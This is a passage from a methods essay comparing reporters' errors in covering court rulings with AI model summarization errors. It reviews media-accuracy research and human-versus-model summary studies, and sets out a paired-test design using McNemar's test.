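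The sentence the producers read was accurate. Both networks dropped the condition "under the Commerce Clause" and so reported the failure of one argument as the failure of the mandate. CNN then made a second error by leaving its reporter's hedge out of the on-screen banner. The reporter said on air, in these or similar words, that the justices "appear" to have struck down the mandate, while the banner read "SUPREME CT. KILLS INDIVIDUAL MANDATE". The codebook would class the missing hedge as a wrong status. Executives at each network also saw the other's report and took it as confirmation.

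Haste alone doesn't explain the mistake. Fifty-two seconds after the Chief Justice began speaking, before either network had put up its banner, Bloomberg reported that the Court had upheld the law. Its team included three journalists who had covered the Court before, and they had read on to the next page.

CNN later said it regretted not waiting to report the "full and complete opinion", according to Poynter (2012). Fox defended its coverage in a statement, which Poynter also printed, saying it had reported each part of the ruling as it heard and read it. That would justify reporting that the mandate had failed under the Commerce Clause, but Fox's banner called the mandate unconstitutional.

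Broadcasters have made a more routine mistake with cases that the Supreme Court refuses to hear. A party that loses in a lower court can ask the Court to review the ruling by petitioning for a writ of certiorari. If the Court denies the petition, the lower ruling remains in force, but the justices have not decided whether it was right.

In *Supreme Court Decided Today or Did It?*, Slotnick and Segal (1994) examined all 41 US network evening news stories about the Supreme Court's decisions to take or refuse cases in its 1989–90 terms. The networks did a credible job of reporting when the Court agreed to hear a case, but were much less reliable when it refused. This puzzled the researchers because some stories got it right. In their book chapter *The Supreme Court Decided Today …*, Slotnick and Segal (2009) quote Toni House, the Court's public information officer, who said she wanted to "smack"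 the news anchor Dan Rather whenever he announced that the Court had "upheld" something.

In *When Is a Cert Denial News?*, the law professor Dorf (2009) gives a later example, the Fox News website's headline "Supreme Court Strikes Down Case From Man Claiming to Be Elvis Presley's Son". The Court had only declined to review the case, as the story below made clear. Dorf thinks that even the accurate phrase "let stand" may lead lay readers to think the justices approved the lower ruling. "The Court declined to hear the appeal" is safer. The codebook would class "upheld" and "strikes down" as wrong status because the Court did act, but with less force than those words imply. Orders refusing review are worth including in a test of models because they are short and the status error is easy to recognize.

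Chester Newland's *Press Coverage of the United States Supreme Court* (1964) recounts how Justice Tom Clark blamed reporters for much of the public anger over the 1962 school prayer decision. Clark thought the coverage was inaccurate mainly because reporters had to cover the ruling quickly, along with many others the Court announced the same day.

Zilis, Wedeking and Denison (2017), in *Hitting the "Bullseye" in Supreme Court Coverage*, review the later research and find that most of it criticizes the coverage. In a 1977 study, more than three quarters of newspaper stories about the Court's decisions did not fully cover their substance. Many reporters have no legal training, and few news organizations employ anyone to cover the Court full time. Zilis and colleagues also compared the language of 1,075 online reports about rulings from the 2014 term with that of the opinions. They measured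 complexity and negativity, because they considered oversimplified reports more prone to error, but did not count errors claim by claim. The research therefore provides many examples of misread rulings but no error rate to compare with a model's. Tillinghast's 40% figure for police and court stories comes from sources' complaints about local news.

Reporters also alter quotations. In research published in 1989, the linguist Adrienne Lehrer compared printed quotations with recordings. According to Deseret News, 40% of the quotations in national publications' reports of the 1984 presidential debates were not verbatim. Newspaper reporters in Arizona and writers for university publications got only 10% of their quotations exactly right. One writer changed "greenery" to "landscaping", and another changed "Spanish" to "Mexican". Lehrer considered most of the changes trivial and none of them deliberate.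 She attributed them to memory, because people can hold the exact words of about one clause before they retain only its meaning.

The reporters were quoting speech, so these rates are less alarming than they would be for quotations from a written ruling. A fair comparison would give reporters and models the same printed text.

An accurate copy of a document also repeats any errors in it. Porlezza and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Breiden of how German news agencies used press releases. The agencies handled the material accurately on the whole, and most of the factual errors in their reports were already in the releases. In a 1999 study, Baerns found that about 90% of the news from agencies was correct, but that newspapers repeated the errors in the rest. In a record comparison that used the press release as the source document, an agency or a model that repeated the release's errors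 would score well.

### Tests that compared people and models

Several studies have given people and models the same documents to summarize. Some used legal or official texts, but none used news reporters' accounts of court rulings.

In early 2024, Amazon tested Llama 2 70B for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates the country's companies and financial markets. The model and ASIC staff each summarized five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, looking for references to ASIC and for recommendations. Assessors who did not know a model was involved gave the staff's summaries 81% of the available points and the model's 47%. They complained that the model's summaries missed nuance and context. The model is long obsolete, and five submissions are a very small sample.

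A year later, the *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025) found the opposite. The benchmarking company Vals AI compared commercial legal tools with lawyers who worked without AI. The lawyers scored 50% for summarizing documents, and the best tool, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, scored 77%. Scores of this kind depend on how many required points a summary includes, so a lawyer who writes briefly can lose marks without making a false statement.

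Brevity may also have lowered the scores of the human-written legal summaries in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025). These summaries scored lowest, although one evaluator complained of "repetition and nonsense" in those by Llama 2. Evaluators called some of the human summaries too brief and noted missing evidence and legal provisions. A few evaluators mistook them for AI output. The study suggests that the human expert wrote concisely because the task was an academic exercise, not work for a client.

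CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025) is the closest of these tests to a reporter's work. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, and her team had ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro summarize transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Clayton County, Georgia; Cleveland; and Long Beach, New York. For each meeting, they wrote three prompts for summaries of about 200 words and three for summaries of about 500, and ran each prompt five times. They compared the results with human-written summaries.

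Every model except Gemini wrote better short summaries than the human writers did, with more facts and almost no invented ones. The simplest prompt, "Give me a short summary of this document", produced the most accurate short summaries. The models' long summaries were worse than the human ones. They included only about half the facts in the human versions and more invented facts than the models' short summaries. The human writers took three to four hours on each summary, while the models took about a minute.

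The result for long summaries is weaker than it looks. If the human summary supplies the list of facts, it scores 100% by definition. Two people who each summarize a three-hour meeting in 500 words will choose different facts. If a second person's summary had included 60% of the first person's facts, the models' 50% would look much better. CJR's advice against publishing AI-generated long summaries may still be sound because of the extra inventions.

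In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries from ten models for conclusions broader than the original, such as "the drug is effective" where the article reported that it had been effective in the patients studied. The odds of such a generalization were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by experts. If 10% of the experts' summaries had overgeneralized, for example, that ratio would mean that about 35% of the models' summaries did. The models overgeneralized more when they were asked to be accurate.

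In a legal summary, the equivalent would be context collapse, such as turning "the Authority may be liable on these facts" into "transit authorities are liable for hazards". The ratio may not carry over to legal summaries, because medical articles and court rulings state their limits in different ways.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, from June 2026, tested the newer models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The material ranged from Chinese fiction to EU legal acts in 24 languages. Three crowd workers rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. They ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66 to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the type of text. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored slightly higher on coherence.

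The researchers also collected new human-written summaries, which no model could have seen in training, and the human summaries' lead over the models' grew. But the tests with short stories showed that crowd workers are poor at finding errors in fluent text, so the faithfulness scores they gave may partly reflect other qualities. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources.

The choice of rater can determine whether human or AI writing ranks higher. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked people's literature reviews above those of AI systems. A Qwen model rating the same kind of material gave the human drafts an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness, against 2,490 for GPT-5.2. Elo scores are calculated from head-to-head contests, and a chess player that far behind an opponent would almost never win. The model agreed more with the experts on whether a review covered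 the expected papers, with a correlation of 0.55 between their scores. The model raters in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* favored human writing, so not every model rater prefers AI writing.

| Comparison | Texts | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| ASIC, 2024 | Inquiry submissions | People |
| Vals AI, 2025 | Legal documents | Legal AI tools |
| *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* | Legal documents | Models |
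| CJR, 2025 | Local government meetings | Most models at 200 words, people at 500 |
| Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025 | Scientific articles | People, who overgeneralized less |
| *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* | Five collections, including EU legal acts | People on content, some models on coherence |
| *LitReview Arena* | Literature reviews | People according to experts, GPT-5.2 according to a model |

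People came out ahead in both the oldest and the newest tests, so progress in AI doesn't explain this pattern. The researchers' scoring criteria explain more of it. Models tended to win when raters counted how much a summary contained, but they tended to lose when raters looked for distortion. The human writers' effort probably mattered too, since a summary that someone spent four hours on is harder to beat than one written as an exercise. All the models tested now have successors, so even the 2026 results describe past systems.

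People and models may also make different kinds of errors. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers associated human writing with bad grammar and missing words, such as "inhalation of 100%" with "oxygen" left out. They noticed that models sometimes wrongly called their own output a systematic review, which the codebook would class as a wrong status. However, the reviewers were partly describing what they expected from each kind of author. They correctly identified whether a person or a model had written a summary only 64% of the time, so they may have attributed some errors to the wrong kind of author.

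### Additions that are true

Reporters often know things that are not in the document. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found that more than 70% of the BBC's own one-line summaries they examined contained something a reader could not find in the article or infer from it. Most of these additions were not mistakes. Each summary was the article's opening sentence, which researchers had separated from the rest to create test material. If a journalist gives a minister's full name in that sentence and only the surname afterwards, the first name is correct but the remaining text does not support it.

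Checking a summary only against its source penalizes writers who add accurate facts from elsewhere. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* argues that people add outside facts mostly to explain, whereas models more often invent them. But the penalty changed the ranking in only one of the paper's five collections, a set of popular science articles. There, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the researchers checked them only against the source, and recovered when the researchers used outside evidence. On EU legal acts, the human summaries were not behind the models on either check.

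Suppose a reporter covering *Harrow* adds that the platform has been closed since March, having seen the locked gate. The ruling doesn't mention the closure, so a rater marks the claim as unsupported. In a comparison with reporters, someone should then check each unsupported claim against outside evidence and record whether it is true. The results might look like this:

| | Reporters | Model |
|---|---|---|
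| Claims checked | 400 | 400 |
| Claims that distort or contradict the ruling | 12 | 20 |
| Unsupported but true | 24 | 2 |
| Unsupported and false | 4 | 8 |
| Error rate, counting all unsupported claims | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Error rate, leaving out true additions | 4.0% | 7.0% |

The model is more faithful to the ruling in this example, but the reporters publish fewer falsehoods. Studies should report both rates, because a lawyer who wants to cite the ruling needs to know how faithful an account is to it, while a newspaper reader mostly needs to know how often the account is false. The exemption should not cover a true fact credited to the wrong source. If the reporter wrote "the court noted that the platform has been closed since March", that would be a misattribution even though the platform is closed.

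### Whether the causes differ

The evidence about why reporters make errors is too weak to establish that reporters and models go wrong for different reasons, even though models don't face deadlines or misremember what someone said. People quoted in newspapers mostly blamed reporters' lack of understanding and deadline pressure, but they were guessing.

In San Jose, Tillinghast asked sources, reporters and editors what caused newspaper errors, and their answers differed. Of the 89 sources who suggested causes, 54% considered haste likely and 31% carelessness. Reporters who admitted an error blamed their own carelessness in 68% of cases, but when asked about newspaper errors in general, 81% of reporters blamed a lack of time to research the background. Eight of the nine editors blamed misunderstandings between reporters and sources, and seven blamed inaccurate paraphrasing.

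The two San Jose papers also provided a rough test of the deadline theory. Reporters had less than an hour to write a story in 86% of cases at the afternoon paper, compared with 16% at the morning paper. Yet the errors that sources reported did not vary much with deadline pressure. Tillinghast cautions that short deadlines also affected which subjects the reporters covered, and sources found fewer errors in some subjects than in others. The test therefore gives the deadline theory little support, though it doesn't rule it out.

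The table assumes that the model has the whole ruling in its prompt and no web access, unless it states otherwise.

| Explanation for reporters' errors | Does it carry over to models? |
|---|---|
| Deadline pressure | No |
| Poor memory for exact words | No, because the model can copy from the text |
| Too few questions put to sources | No, because neither writer needs interviews to summarize a ruling |
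| Stopping before the end of the document | Only if the system cuts off or skips part of it |
| Copying other people's mistakes | Yes, if the system searches the web |
| Losing limits when shortening a text | Yes |
| Lack of understanding | Perhaps |

A model could easily repeat CNN's 2012 mistake. If it retrieved only the second page of the syllabus, it would have the Commerce Clause argument but not the tax argument, and could write the same wrong headline even without time pressure. A second model that shortened "appears to have struck down" for a notification could drop "appears", as the control room did. Systems that find the same error in several news reports and treat those reports as independent make a mistake similar to the two networks' false confirmation of each other.

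It is harder to tell whether an error comes from a lack of understanding. A reporter who writes that the Supreme Court "upheld" a ruling it refused to review may not know the difference, or may know it and choose a familiar verb. The same is true of a model. To separate the two explanations, the researcher can open a new chat, supply the *Harrow* ruling and ask who wrote the warning about bankruptcy. If the model names the dissenting judge, it probably made the earlier error while writing the summary. If it names the court, it gets the speaker wrong even when asked directly. A reporter could take the same test but, unlike a model in a new chat, would remember the first attempt.

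The causes of errors are easier to test in models than in reporters, because a researcher can change one condition and run the model again, whereas a reporter would already know the ruling the second time. Suppose a model made errors in its 150-word summaries of 18 rulings. The researcher asks for 300-word summaries of the same rulings, and the errors disappear in 11 cases. Some might have disappeared on any second run, so the researcher also repeats the 150-word task. If the errors disappear in 4 cases there, the extra length probably accounts for about 7 of the 11.

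### A fair comparison

The reporters and the model should receive the same stored version of each ruling, the same instructions and the same word limit. Neither should have access to the web or other coverage, and the rulings should be new to both. A study might ask 20 reporters to summarize five rulings each, because 100 summaries by one reporter would mostly measure that reporter's performance. The researcher should give the reporters a realistic amount of time and publish how long they had.

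Reporters' accounts and model summaries need the same editing for a fair comparison. Newspapers usually have an editor check a story, so comparing published stories with raw model output measures a newsroom against an unaided model. The researcher can leave both sets unedited or give both to the same editor.

Published news stories can replace commissioned summaries, but they are harder to compare with model summaries because they contain interviews, reactions and background that raters can't check against the ruling. The researcher would need to mark the sentences that report the ruling and ask the model for a summary as long as those sentences combined. This comparison would describe real coverage better but leave more differences uncontrolled.

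Hiding authorship is also harder with published stories, since a quotation from an interview shows that a reporter wrote the story. With commissioned summaries, the raters can follow the blinding procedure described earlier. Human raters should make the final judgments, since a model rater might show the same bias seen in *LitReview Arena*.

Each ruling now has two summaries, and the analysis should keep the pairs together. Some rulings are confusing enough to trip up everyone, and comparing two summaries of the same ruling removes that source of variation. Suppose the raters record whether each summary of 100 rulings contains at least one error:

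| | Reporter made an error | Reporter made no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model made an error | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Model made no error | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The model erred on 30% of the rulings and the reporters on 20%. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how easily chance could produce a gap this large. It uses only the 26 rulings on which exactly one of the two erred, because the 12 that both got wrong and the 62 that both got right don't show which is more accurate. If the model and the reporters were equally error-prone, each would be equally likely to have made the error on any of the 26 rulings, so each should account for about 13 of the errors.

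The actual split was 18 to 8. The probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is:

*p* = 2 × [C(26,0) + C(26,1) + … + C(26,8)] / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.076

C(26,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* rulings out of 26. If the writers were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Many textbooks give a quicker version of the test, which divides the squared difference by the sum:

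(18 − 8)² / (18 + 8) = 3.85

This corresponds to a *p* of 0.0499, just under 5%. A common correction for small samples subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 3.12 and a *p* of 0.078. The same data can be significant or not, depending on the formula. A computer can calculate the exact version instantly, so the researcher should choose it before seeing the results.

The estimated gap in accuracy between reporters and the model is 10 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from 0 to 20, so the data are compatible with almost no difference and with a large one. The *p* of 0.076 therefore doesn't show that the two are equally accurate. If the model alone really erred on 18% of rulings and reporters alone on 8%, a study would need slightly more than 200 rulings to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

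Treating the summaries as two unrelated samples would raise *p* from the quick formula's 0.05 to about 0.10, because it would ignore evidence that the two writers often struggled with the same rulings.

The test also assumes that each ruling is a separate piece of evidence. If one careless reporter wrote the summaries for five of the eight rulings on which only the reporters erred, the result reflects that person's work more than the work of reporters in general. The researcher should therefore publish the errors for each reporter, without names, and check whether leaving out any one reporter changes the result.

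The researcher should also repeat the test with only the errors that scored 3 or 4 for severity. The same method works for a single type of error. Suppose only the model made a wrong-status error on 12 rulings, and only the reporter did on 2. This suggests that the model is worse at preserving status, but the result (exact *p* = 0.013) counts as significant only if the researcher named wrong status as the main comparison before the raters began. A researcher who tests all eight codes has up to a 34% chance of finding at least one *p* below 0.05 by luck, if the tests are independent. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by eight, giving 0.6%, which this result would not meet.
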